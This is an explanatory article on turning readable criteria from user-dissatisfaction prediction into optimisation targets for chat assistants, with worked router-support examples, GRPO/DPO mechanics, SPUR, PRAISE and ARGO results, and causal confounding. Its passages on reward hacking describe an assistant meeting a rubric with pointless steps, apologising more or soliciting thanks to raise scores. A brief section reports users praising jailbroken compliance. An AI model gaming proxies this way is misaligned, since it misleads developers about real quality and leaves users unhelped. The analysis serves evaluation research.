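# Interpretable evaluator criteria as optimisation targets for generative models

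## From predicting dissatisfaction to changing the generator

Developers who run conversational AI systems often build a second model that predicts, from the text of a conversation, whether the user was dissatisfied. Some of these predictions come with reasons in ordinary language, such as "the answer ignores part of the request". Developers will want to use these reasons to improve the system as well as to count bad conversations, and a program can check every answer for such faults before anyone reads it. The reasons become optimisation targets when a procedure changes the system's behaviour to score better on them. Most of the difficulty of the subject arises because a better score does not guarantee that users are better served.

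Suppose a company sells home internet routers and puts an assistant on its support page. The assistant is a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It is the *generator*, the model whose outputs the company hopes to improve. A few users press the thumbs-down button. Others show dissatisfaction in their next message by correcting the assistant, asking the same thing again or giving up on the topic. All of these are *dissatisfaction signals*. *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* describes similar behaviour among users of Microsoft's chat assistant, who voiced frustration or switched topics when they ran into a mistake.

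The company trains a classifier to predict the thumbs-down from the transcript, and has a language model sum up what the bad conversations have in common. It gets back four *criteria*, each a readable statement that one can check against a conversation:

- The assistant repeats the same diagnostic steps without adding anything new.
- The answer ignores part of the request.
- The assistant apologises.
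- The user changes the subject.

*RUBICON Rubric Based Evaluation of Domain Specific Human AI Conversations* (2024) lists the criterion about repeated steps, in nearly these words, among the dissatisfaction criteria for an assistant that helps programmers debug code. The other three criteria are illustrations. All four might predict complaints well, but the company can't use them all in the same way. A change of subject is something the user does, so it can serve only as a symptom. An *actionable criterion* has to describe the output itself, and changing the output to suit it has to change how satisfied users are. An apology is part of the output, but removing it may neither improve the user's mood nor fix the router.

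An *evaluator* is anything that scores the generator's outputs or the conversations they occur in. The company's classifier is an evaluator that reads the whole conversation, including the complaint. To improve answers, the company needs an evaluator that can assess an answer before the user sees it, using only the answer and what came before it. So the company drops the criterion about changing the subject, rewrites the faults as things a good answer does or avoids, and gives each a weight. The result is a *rubric*, a set of criteria with weights and a rule for combining them into one score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also requires that the criteria be separate from one another and that different evaluators can check each one and reach the same result.

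Another language model, called the *judge* (or, in some papers, the verifier), reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests several scoring rules, the simplest of which adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose the router rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to "addresses every part of the request", 0.7 to "repeats no step that the user has already tried" and 0.3 to "names the light or menu to look at". An answer that covers the whole request and names the right light, but tells the user to restart the router again, scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Naming the light is a *presence-based* criterion, which an answer meets by including something, while repeating no step is an *absence-based* criterion, which an answer meets by avoiding a fault.

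That number becomes a *reward* once a training or search procedure tries to raise it. The more established source of rewards is a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and outputs a number with no explanation. A careful developer also keeps a *reference judge*, a stronger or independent model that is used to check the results and never to supply the reward.

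### Four ways a criterion can act on a generator

The least invasive way to use the rubric is to select among the generator's outputs without changing the generator. The generator writes eight answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the company sends the user the highest-scoring one. This is *best-of-n*, here with n equal to 8. It multiplies the compute needed for every reply, and it can't deliver an answer that the generator would never have written.

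In revision, the judge returns the criteria that an answer failed, and the generator uses that list to write a new draft. A criterion such as "The user has already restarted the router" gives the generator specific information it can act on, which a score of 0.65 doesn't. Microsoft sketched a similar aim, a process that takes an exchange that left the user unsatisfied and produces a better response.

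Most assistants also follow a prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The company can add a line to it ("ask what the user has tried before proposing a step"), or have a program try many wordings and keep the one whose answers score highest on a sample of old questions. The company pays for this search once instead of at every reply. The new line affects all conversations, including those that never had the fault.

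Training changes the generator's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely the model is to write each next token. (Engineers also call these weights, but they are unrelated to the weights in a rubric.) After training, no judge needs to run while a user waits, but the developer can no longer undo the change by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

### Training on pairs and training on scores

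Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or a judge has marked the better answer. The preference can also come from scoring both answers with a rubric. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this single step can replace fitting a reward model and then training against it, because the reward can be expressed through the model's own probabilities. If the trained model is twice as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer's implicit reward is β log 2, where β is a number the developer chooses, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and cancels when two answers are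 compared. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight in each update, and a cruder version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the model does not generate and test new answers during training.

In reinforcement learning on a score, the generator, now called the *policy*, produces new answers as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one such method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to one prompt (64 in that work, 16 in the rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and an evaluator scores each. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 come out at about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.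 The update raises the probability of every token in the top answer and lowers that of every token in the bottom one, while the middle two have no effect. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs an additional model, typically about the size of the policy, to estimate the expected score; GRPO uses the group's average instead. A drawback for rubrics is that a criterion that all the answers in a group meet, or that all of them fail, adds the same amount to every score and so contributes nothing to the update.

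GRPO's objective also includes a drift penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for such a penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the answers from collapsing into a single high-scoring form. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a later variant of GRPO, omits the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, but the penalty in those tests measured distance from the recent version of the policy that had written the answers, so the result doesn't directly show how much it helps to penalise distance from the starting model. The penalty is also the same for useful and harmful changes of the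 same size.

### Predicting and intervening

To be a good optimisation target, a criterion must predict what happens when we change the feature it measures. Data showing that the criterion predicts which conversations went badly may not be enough to establish this.

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) explain in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that an algorithm may predict very well which heart-failure patients will die within five years. An earlier hospital stay may be one of its useful predictors, but nobody would try to save lives by keeping patients out of hospital. In a commercial example from *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020), past records link higher prices to higher demand, but demand may fall if a program raises prices because of that link.

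The apology on the router company's list could well be a predictor of this kind. The assistant apologises after it gets something wrong, so apologies are more common in conversations that end in complaints. A generator that learned to leave them out would score better on the classifier, even though its answers would be just as wrong and less polite.

Differences between users can produce the same illusion. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) imagine medical experts and lay people using one assistant. The experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and tend to like such answers because of their work. Because the people who rate the answers also wrote the questions, the ratings mix the effect of the jargon with the difference between the readers. A reward model trained on the experts' ratings might therefore recommend jargon for everyone.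 Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that reward models have to predict "what if" cases, such as a lay person receiving an answer full of jargon, and that fitting them to past choices is poor preparation for this.

A classifier could catch nearly every complaint and still yield a list of criteria that is useless for improving answers. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) points out that even when a researcher knows the true causal relation, a different function may predict better. Hernán and colleagues hold that no metric computed from the observed data can establish how accurate a causal estimate is. The direct way to test whether a change based on the criteria improves answers is to make it for a random half of users and compare the two halves.

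Reinforcement learning runs many experiments, as the policy tries variations and the algorithm keeps what works, but this does not by itself solve the problem. Hernán and colleagues accept that prediction is enough to guide action in Go, where known rules fix the consequences of every move. In GRPO with a rubric, however, the outcome of each experiment is the judge's score, and no user is present. The procedure therefore finds what raises the score, and whatever it reveals about users depends entirely on how the score relates to them.

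### What readability offers and what it leaves open

Developers still have good reasons to like readable criteria. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences tend to reward superficial features such as an answer's length or formatting, and this bias can't be seen in the score. In a rubric, the same bias would be a written criterion, such as "the answer runs to at least three paragraphs", which someone could delete. The company can also change a criterion's weight without collecting new data. A support engineer who has never trained a model can object that a second restart is sometimes the right advice and suggest better wording. When a new version of the assistant scores worse, the results for each criterion give a first idea of where it went wrong. There is also some evidence that rubrics help in training. The best rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues outperformed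 training on a judge's overall rating given without a rubric.

Being readable does not make a criterion correct. "The assistant apologises" is as easy to read as "the answer ignores part of the request", but it may predict dissatisfaction without causing it. According to *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation* (2023), whether one can read causal effects off a predictive model depends on its inputs and not on whether its workings are transparent, so an opaque model may qualify where a readable one does not. Readable lists can also go wrong in other ways. Users complain about what they notice, so a confident wrong answer about security settings may draw no complaint and never reach the list. A judge may also apply a criterion differently from the people who approved it. For example, it may decide that an answer addresses every part of the request when the answer mentions each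 part but solves none.

The judge's score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the desired quality. In the router case, several steps separate it from what the company wants, which is customers whose internet works. The company observes only some of their complaints, the classifier predicts those complaints imperfectly, the criteria describe in words what the classifier bases its predictions on, and the judge makes its own errors in applying the criteria. Each step may be reliable for ordinary answers but fail for answers selected or optimised to score well.

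*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy without improving the quality it stands for. The term doesn't imply that the generator intends this. For example, an answer can meet the criterion "repeats no step that the user has already tried" by working out what is wrong with the connection, or by proposing a new but pointless step, such as moving the router to another shelf. The judge passes both, and the pointless step is probably easier to produce. With best-of-8, the company has this problem only when one of the eight drafts contains such a step, but a long training run could make it the assistant's standard reply.

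## Learning readable criteria from dissatisfied users

The router company got its four criteria by having a language model summarise its bad conversations. Lin, Neville and colleagues developed a systematic version of this step at Microsoft and named it SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). They describe it in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024). Their main data were 50,000 anonymised conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chat assistant, labelled with the user's like or dislike.

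### From thumbs to twenty criteria

SPUR uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for all three of its steps. To extract reasons, GPT-4 processes one conversation at a time, with a prompt stating that the user disliked it, and lists up to three ways the user expressed dissatisfaction. The prompt forbids guessing beyond the text and allows the answer "none" if GPT-4 finds nothing in the user's messages. A similar prompt covers the conversations that users liked. SPUR doesn't ask users for their reasons, so the reasons it extracts are GPT-4's explanations of an outcome given in the prompt.

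Lin and colleagues then condense the reasons, which are too many for one prompt and mostly repeat one another in different words. GPT-4 writes a list of ten criteria from the first 100 reasons, then writes a new list of ten from that list and the next 100 reasons, and so on to the last batch. They do this separately for likes and dislikes, which gives ten satisfaction criteria and ten dissatisfaction criteria. The procedure favours common complaints, so a serious fault that few users ran into will probably drop off the list in a later batch.

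To score a new conversation, GPT-4 answers yes or no to each of the twenty criteria. A no counts as 0, and for each yes GPT-4 gives a number from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is likely to affect the user's overall satisfaction. The final score is the sum for the satisfaction criteria minus the sum for the dissatisfaction criteria, so it lies between −100 and +100. If a user thanks the assistant (6) but repeats a request (5) and points out an error (8), the conversation scores 6 − (5 + 8) = −7.

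Lin and colleagues learned the Copilot criteria from about 400 labelled conversations and tested them on 80% of the data. The table shows their weighted F1 scores as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of conversations assigned to a class that belong there) and recall (the share of conversations in a class that the method finds). Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, weighted by class size. MWOZ and SGD contain conversations with assistants that handle bookings and information requests, and ReDial contains film recommendations.

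| Method | Bing Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| Linear regression on embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| GPT-4 without learned criteria | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two labelled examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 52.7 | 40.7 | 58.6 | 48.2 |

The learned criteria add seven points to what GPT-4 achieves unaided on Copilot, though less than one point on SGD. Showing GPT-4 two labelled conversations made it worse, probably because two examples can't cover the many ways in which people express displeasure. The reward model did badly on all four datasets. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its training, which used the preferences of people who had not taken part in the conversations. (Its 52.7 on Copilot looks like an error. It is higher than both the precision of 43.6 and the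 recall of 52.0 in the same row, and a weighted F1 can't exceed the average of the two.)

The most interesting comparison is with a linear regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The regression gives no reasons for its predictions. On Copilot it comes within about two points of SPUR, so readable criteria don't reduce accuracy there, but they don't improve it much either. The regression falls far behind on the other three datasets, where it had fewer than 100 training conversations. When trained on tens of thousands of Copilot conversations, a regression on both the embeddings and SPUR's twenty scores did better than one on embeddings alone, which suggests that the criteria contain some information that the embeddings lack.

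Criteria learned from one assistant work less well on another. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Copilot criteria with criteria learned from each of the other datasets, weighted F1 rose by 20.8% on MWOZ, 9.5% on SGD and 9.2% on ReDial. Eight of the ten dissatisfaction criteria for MWOZ were not on the Copilot list, including that the assistant confirmed something that turned out to be false and that the user had to ask for basic details the assistant should have offered. The router company would do better to learn its own criteria than to use Microsoft's.

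### Symptoms and faults on the same list

SPUR is designed to measure satisfaction, and its scoring prompt instructs GPT-4 to evaluate the user's messages and use the assistant's replies only as context. This limits how many of the criteria could serve as optimisation targets. Four of the ten dissatisfaction criteria for Copilot describe only the user, who repeats a request, takes a negative tone, switches topic abruptly or ignores the assistant's questions. Four others concern output that lacks images or links the user expected, is generic or irrelevant, is too long and technical, or is too dry. Nearly all the satisfaction criteria describe user behaviour, such as giving thanks, asking follow-up questions or sharing personal details.

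Some of the criteria would be bad targets even though they may predict user satisfaction well. One satisfaction criterion is that the user corrects the assistant's mistakes politely and cooperatively. This is a reasonable sign of a good mood, but an assistant optimised for it would need to make mistakes. A dissatisfaction criterion applies when the user points out an error and the assistant neither acknowledges it nor apologises. An assistant could avoid meeting this criterion by apologising more, without getting any more answers right.

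WildFeedback, a later method for training generators, reuses SPUR's criteria, so these details matter beyond the measurement of satisfaction.

### Keeping only the criteria that improve a prediction

SPUR keeps a criterion because it sums up many reasons, and has no step that removes a criterion for being useless. Lin and colleagues found afterwards that average scores on all twenty criteria differed in the expected direction between liked and disliked conversations. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) includes a step for removing useless criteria in its search. Its method, PRAISE, labels each user message as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied.

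PRAISE starts from three to five criteria written by people. In each round, GPT-4 receives the criteria that have worked so far and those that have not, and proposes five new ones, such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly". For each one, a smaller model writes five messages that a user might send, such as "I really appreciate your help". An embedding model converts these invented messages and the real ones into vectors. A real message's value for the criterion is the sum of its similarities to the five invented messages.

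These values go into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of them into a probability for each label. The program adds one new criterion at a time and keeps it only if the regression's score improves on held-out validation conversations. To keep the list readable, it then retains at most 30 or 50 criteria, choosing those with the largest coefficients. The program sometimes gives GPT-4 a different prompt that asks for unconventional but plausible criteria. The probability of this starts at 10% and doubles after each round without improvement.

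Kim and colleagues report macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. PRAISE scored 57.3 on MWOZ, 63.2 on SGD and 63.9 on ReDial. The strongest earlier method, an opaque neural model, scored 54.9, 62.5 and 60.0, so the gain is modest, and on SGD it is less than a point. SPUR scored only 36.4, 32.1 and 42.3. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the change of task, because SPUR judges whole conversations and has no neutral class, so they had to add one by treating scores near zero as neutral. SPUR's scores here are therefore weak evidence of how well its criteria work on the task it was designed for.

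Some criteria will pass PRAISE's test by luck, because fifty rounds of five proposals allow up to 250 candidates, all judged on about 100 validation conversations. The program also compares each candidate in a round with the same baseline, so two criteria that mean nearly the same thing can both pass.

The readable reason for a label may be wrong even when the label is right. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the assistant is about to book concert tickets in New York and the user replies, "No, It needs to be near Seattle, WA." PRAISE correctly predicts dissatisfaction, but one of the two criteria it offers as reasons is "User requests additional information", when the user is in fact correcting a mistake. A developer who relied on this reason might make the assistant give longer answers, which would not fix its error about the city.

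PRAISE takes little compute to run, because scoring a new message needs only the embeddings and the regression. However, its features depend entirely on what the user writes after receiving an answer, so they can't score an answer before anyone has read it.

### Extracting criteria from a reward model

Readable criteria can also come from a reward model trained on many human preferences. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), a method from OpenAI. It searches for a rubric that makes a judge prefer the same answers as the reward model.

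Take a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂. The reward model gives a probability that y₁ is better. A judge that has read the rubric also gives one. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average of

KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

over many such pairs, where rm stands for the reward model's probability and llm for the judge's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the reward model gives y₁ a probability of 0.9 and the judge gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23. If the judge gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76. The objective therefore tolerates a judge that is somewhat less sure than the reward model and heavily penalises one that confidently prefers the other answer.

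Since a rubric is text, Sodhi and colleagues train a language model to write it. The model writes several candidate rubrics, and a fixed judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. A rubric earns a higher reward the more closely the judge's verdicts match the reward model's, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that earn high rewards. A summary of what worked and what failed then goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Here reinforcement learning trains only the model that writes the rubrics, not the one that generates the answers.

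Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One was trained on data from population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on data from population B, experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for population A puts relevance and concrete results first and accuracy fourth, and describes concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". According to the rubric, the reward model also seems to score answers higher when they accept the user's premise, and may penalise caution. The rubric for population B puts delivering exactly what was requested, with few extras, first and factual accuracy second. It penalises made-up details and claims to have done things that the assistant can't do. We can't attribute all the differences between the rubrics to the people, because the two populations also saw different prompts and answers.

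On population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy, against about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model gives a cleaner signal because it smooths over noise in the choices. That is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair. They do not state which labels they used to score these two figures, and elsewhere in the post accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it does here too, only the first group of rubrics was tested on the target it was trained for. In that case, the judge also disagrees with the reward model on about one pair in four even with the better rubrics, so either the rubrics leave out some of what the reward model has learned or the judge can't fully apply them.

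For population B, the rubrics became simpler as training went on, and accuracy rose. Rubrics from the first 200 steps contained caps and overrides, such as a rule that limited the overall score to 3 if the answer invented a citation. Later rubrics used percentage weights instead. After step 600, most of the weights disappeared too, and the judge determined how to combine the criteria. A person can still read each criterion, but without the weights they can't work out how much it counts.

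ARGO's criteria have an advantage over those of SPUR and PRAISE as targets because they describe answers and don't depend on the user's reaction. But they also reproduce the reward model's mistakes, as the method intends. In a test on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a stronger layout even though its buttons were broken, and the learned rubric gave more weight to content and appearance than to whether the page worked. A developer who used such a rubric unedited would train the generator towards attractive pages with broken buttons. The developer could edit the rubric, but Sodhi and colleagues say it remains unclear how reliably an edit would carry over to the behaviour of a model trained on it.

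### How well dissatisfaction and its reasons can be detected

The satisfaction labels for MWOZ, SGD and ReDial come from annotators who read the conversations, and outside readers often misjudge what a user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya et al., 2026) used labels from the users themselves. Its data are 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a response, and the task was to identify those messages.

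Saito and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about 17.8% on these data. The best detectors reached about 33%, which is still far from reliable. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, scored 25.9% when it saw the user's message.

For optimisation, a detector's performance with only the assistant's response matters more. GPT-5.1 fell to 20.3% in that condition, barely above chance. A small model trained for the task reached 32.0%, almost the same as with the user's message (33.1%), but its results varied a lot between random splits of the data. Messages from one conversation could also end up in both the training and test sets, which may have helped the trained models by letting them recognise a topic.

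Dissatisfied users don't always sound dissatisfied. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER". Several detectors did better when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. The messages for which this helped averaged about 10 words, against 28 for those that were easy to detect in every condition. GPT-5.1 made the opposite error when a user pasted in a line of code after an unrelated answer. It classified the user as dissatisfied because the topic had changed. SPUR's criteria for Copilot include an abrupt change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction, so they would presumably lead to the same error.

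Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, had much more data and could compare predicted reasons with the reasons people gave. They studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above web search results. A pop-up questionnaire asked users of a commercial search engine to rate the overview from 1 to 5 and choose reasons from a menu, which yielded 6,589 rated searches. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to interpret each user's behaviour, such as how long the overview stayed on the screen, which results they opened and whether they rephrased the query, and then to predict the rating.

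The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.46, which corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in the ratings. The best method that used only the query and the overview reached 0.37. Another of these methods followed Gunjal and colleagues, with a language model writing a rubric from the query alone and a judge applying it to the overview, and reached 0.34. Measures of whether an overview was faithful to its sources had almost no correlation with satisfaction (below 0.11), while measures of whether it addressed the query reached about 0.3. Most users probably don't notice when an overview departs from its sources, so ratings like these would give a developer little reason to include accuracy among the criteria.

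Predicting the reasons was harder. In 662 of 1,318 test searches (50.2%), at least one predicted reason matched one that the user had chosen. This figure includes satisfied users, who chose from a list of good points, so it is not a success rate for diagnosing complaints. The test was also lenient. The model interpreted about four pieces of behaviour per search, GPT-5 assigned each interpretation to a category on the menu, and only one had to match. A stricter measure, the number of reasons shared by the two sets divided by the number of distinct reasons across both, averaged 19%.

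In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a version of the model misidentified why a user was dissatisfied. The user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 43 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The model's explanation was that the overview had not provided what the user wanted. In fact, the user found the overview too wordy, and the new query followed up on the layout it had recommended. A criterion based on the model's explanation would have favoured adding material to an overview that was already too long.

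### Who gives feedback, and how noisy it is

All of these methods learn from people who reacted in some way. Lin and colleagues compared use of the like and dislike buttons with written feedback over a week of live Copilot traffic. They found that users gave more of their positive feedback with the buttons and more of their negative feedback in words. They report only relative frequencies, so the share of users who gave any feedback is unknown. Users would seem more satisfied to a company that learned only from the buttons than to one that also read their messages. Pressing the dislike button also gives no reason, unlike the inline comments that some other methods use to learn criteria.

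In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contains everyday use of OpenAI's models by people who got free access in return for sharing their logs, while many LMSYS-Chat-1M users were there to compare models. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. In the negative feedback, users rephrased their request, complained with or without offering a correction, or asked for something that was missing. These figures exclude users who gave up after one bad answer, because they sent no later message.

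Two annotators sometimes disagreed about which messages contained feedback. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was 0.60 when they also had to name the type of feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse. It found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Criteria learned from its output would be based on about a third of the feedback, along with many messages that contained none.

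In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read them and found that users tended to praise the assistant when it complied with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS, many users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it to break its own rules) and praised it to encourage it. A method that learns what satisfies users from such conversations could therefore produce criteria that reward harmful answers.

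Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints improve a generator. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either with the complaint in view or from the original request alone, and trained two smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, rewrites that used the complaint helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, where one model scored 6.86 out of 10, compared with 6.38 when trained on rewrites made without it. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaint lowered the same model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other's from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

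Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One error made a database command erase every user account instead of only the inactive ones. A language model then revised each answer with or without a simulated user complaint. A strong model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, and a small model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. On real complaints, the strong model's figures were 89% with the complaint and 70% without it, and the small model's were 53% and 26%.

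The planted errors give a clean test, but the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint about it, so the complaints were accurate by design. The test shows what good feedback can do, not how much real feedback is good. The results on real complaints are less certain because they rely on a judge to decide whether each revision dealt with the complaint. This favours the reviser that had read the complaint, and the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

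Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a strong judge often failed to prefer the revision that had benefited from feedback. In real conversations where, by their measure, only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the strong reviser and 54% for the small one. Some of the pessimism about feedback may therefore come from the judges. Liu and colleagues also relied on model-based scores, so their results could understate the value of complaints, although this would not easily explain why the same kind of training helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

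The most useful result from Don-Yehiya and colleagues for learning criteria may be that a language model judged only 47.9% of the real complaints to apply to every user who asked the same question. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but "the recipe is vegan" is a poor criterion for everyone else. SPUR has no step that separates complaints that apply to everyone from those that don't. Condensing thousands of reasons into ten will remove most one-off wishes, but a preference that many users share can remain and become a criterion for users who don't share it.

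### What accuracy on held-out conversations shows

A weighted F1 of 75.4 on conversations that SPUR had not seen shows that its criteria pick up real regularities in how Copilot users express approval and displeasure. The criteria are good enough to count bad conversations and find examples worth reading. But the held-out conversations still include the user's reaction, and SPUR's scoring prompt tells GPT-4 to base its score on that reaction. A company that wants to use the criteria as an optimisation target should run a harder test, in which the judge sees only the request and the answer and has to predict whether the user gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The results for AI overviews suggest how much worse the judge could do, since the best correlation there dropped from 0.46 to 0.37 without data on user behaviour.

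The accuracy of a whole list is also weak evidence about any one criterion on it. Thanks and angry words could account for most of SPUR's accuracy, while "the answer is long and complex" adds almost nothing. The company can check this by removing the criteria that describe only the user and measuring the accuracy of the remaining list. PRAISE tests criteria one at a time, but a criterion such as the apology in the router example can improve its regression without being a cause of dissatisfaction.

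Held-out conversations usually come from the same assistant and the same sort of users as the training data, so they cannot show whether a criterion will still track satisfaction after the assistant is trained on it. For example, follow-up questions are one of SPUR's signs of satisfaction, and with the current Copilot they may well reflect curiosity. If Microsoft trained Copilot to attract more of them, it could do so by leaving things out of its answers, and users would then ask follow-up questions because they had not got what they asked for. To detect this, Microsoft would have to collect new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from people using the retrained version.

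## Testing whether acting on a criterion reduces dissatisfaction

New ratings after retraining show whether a whole set of changes helped, but they come late and can't separate the effect of one criterion from that of another. A company would rather know before retraining which criteria are worth acting on. Whether a criterion is worth acting on depends on why it predicts dissatisfaction.

### Symptoms, accompaniments and causes

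A criterion may predict dissatisfaction because it is a *symptom*, as when a user repeats a question because the answer didn't help. It may instead be an *accompaniment*, a property of the output that is common in bad conversations but doesn't make them bad, as the assistant's apology probably is. Or it may be a *cause*, so that changing the property changes how satisfied users are. All three can make a classifier more accurate, but acting on a criterion can reduce dissatisfaction only if the criterion is a cause.

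The generator can't satisfy a symptom directly because it doesn't write the user's messages. It can only influence them, sometimes in ways that don't help the user. An assistant that ended every answer with "A quick thank-you lets me know this worked" would probably collect more thanks, which SPUR counts as a sign of satisfaction, without solving any more problems.

At least thirteen of the twenty criteria that Lin and colleagues published for Copilot describe what the user does. One of these applies when the user requests a task within the assistant's abilities, so it mainly identifies easy requests rather than reactions to an answer. Another criterion, listed as a sign of dissatisfaction, is that the conversation ends before the task is done, which either the user or the assistant could cause. Lin and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether each criterion was associated with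 users' likes and dislikes, but a symptom of satisfaction or dissatisfaction can pass that test as easily as a cause.

Symptoms are still useful for finding faults in earlier answers. Suppose a router customer writes, "I told you, I've restarted it twice." An analyst compares the assistant's previous answer with what the user had said by then and finds that it recommended a restart. The candidate fault is "the answer proposes a step that the user has already tried", which a judge can check before the user replies. The analyst then counts how often this fault occurs in answers that drew no complaint. If it is just as common there, the complaint probably had another source.

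Sometimes a complaint has no fault behind it. One criterion that SPUR learned from the MWOZ booking conversations is that the user had to settle for a second choice, because of limited availability or because the recommendations didn't match. Better recommendations would fix the mismatch, but rewording the answer won't make a table available in a full restaurant. An analyst who has already read the complaint may also be too quick to accept a fault that fits it. Tracing therefore yields possible causes, which the company still has to test.

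### A criterion that points the wrong way

Suppose the router company's list also includes "the answer is long", which resembles a criterion on the Copilot list. The company has 1,000 conversations and knows which users were dissatisfied and how hard each problem was. The numbers are invented.

| Problems | Long answers | Dissatisfied | Short answers | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (400) | 320 | 128 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
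| Easy (600) | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 380 | 131 (34.5%) | 620 | 94 (15.2%) |

Long answers did better than short ones on both hard and easy problems, but they look more than twice as bad overall because 84% of the long answers went to hard problems, compared with 13% of the short ones. Difficulty is a *confounder*, meaning it influences both the length of the answer and the user's satisfaction. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

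If the company made every answer short, and the rates within each row are causal, half of the 400 users with hard problems and a tenth of the 600 with easy ones would be dissatisfied. That is 260 people, or 26%, up from 22.5% before the change, so acting on the criterion would increase dissatisfaction even though the criterion is a good predictor of it. Making every answer long would reduce the figure to 19%.

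In symbols, the company needs

P(dissatisfied | do(short)) = Σ P(dissatisfied | short, d) × P(d),

where d is the difficulty, the sum runs over hard and easy, and do(short) means that the company made the answer short instead of merely observing that it was. The misleading figure of 15.2% comes from the same rates, but weights them by P(d | short), the mix of problems that happened to get short answers.

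The assumption that the rates are causal could easily be wrong. Perhaps the assistant writes long answers to hard problems mainly when the user has described the fault in detail, and such users are easier to help. The ten-point gap in the first row might then be due to the users rather than the length of the answers. The company can't correct for this if it never recorded how detailed the descriptions were.

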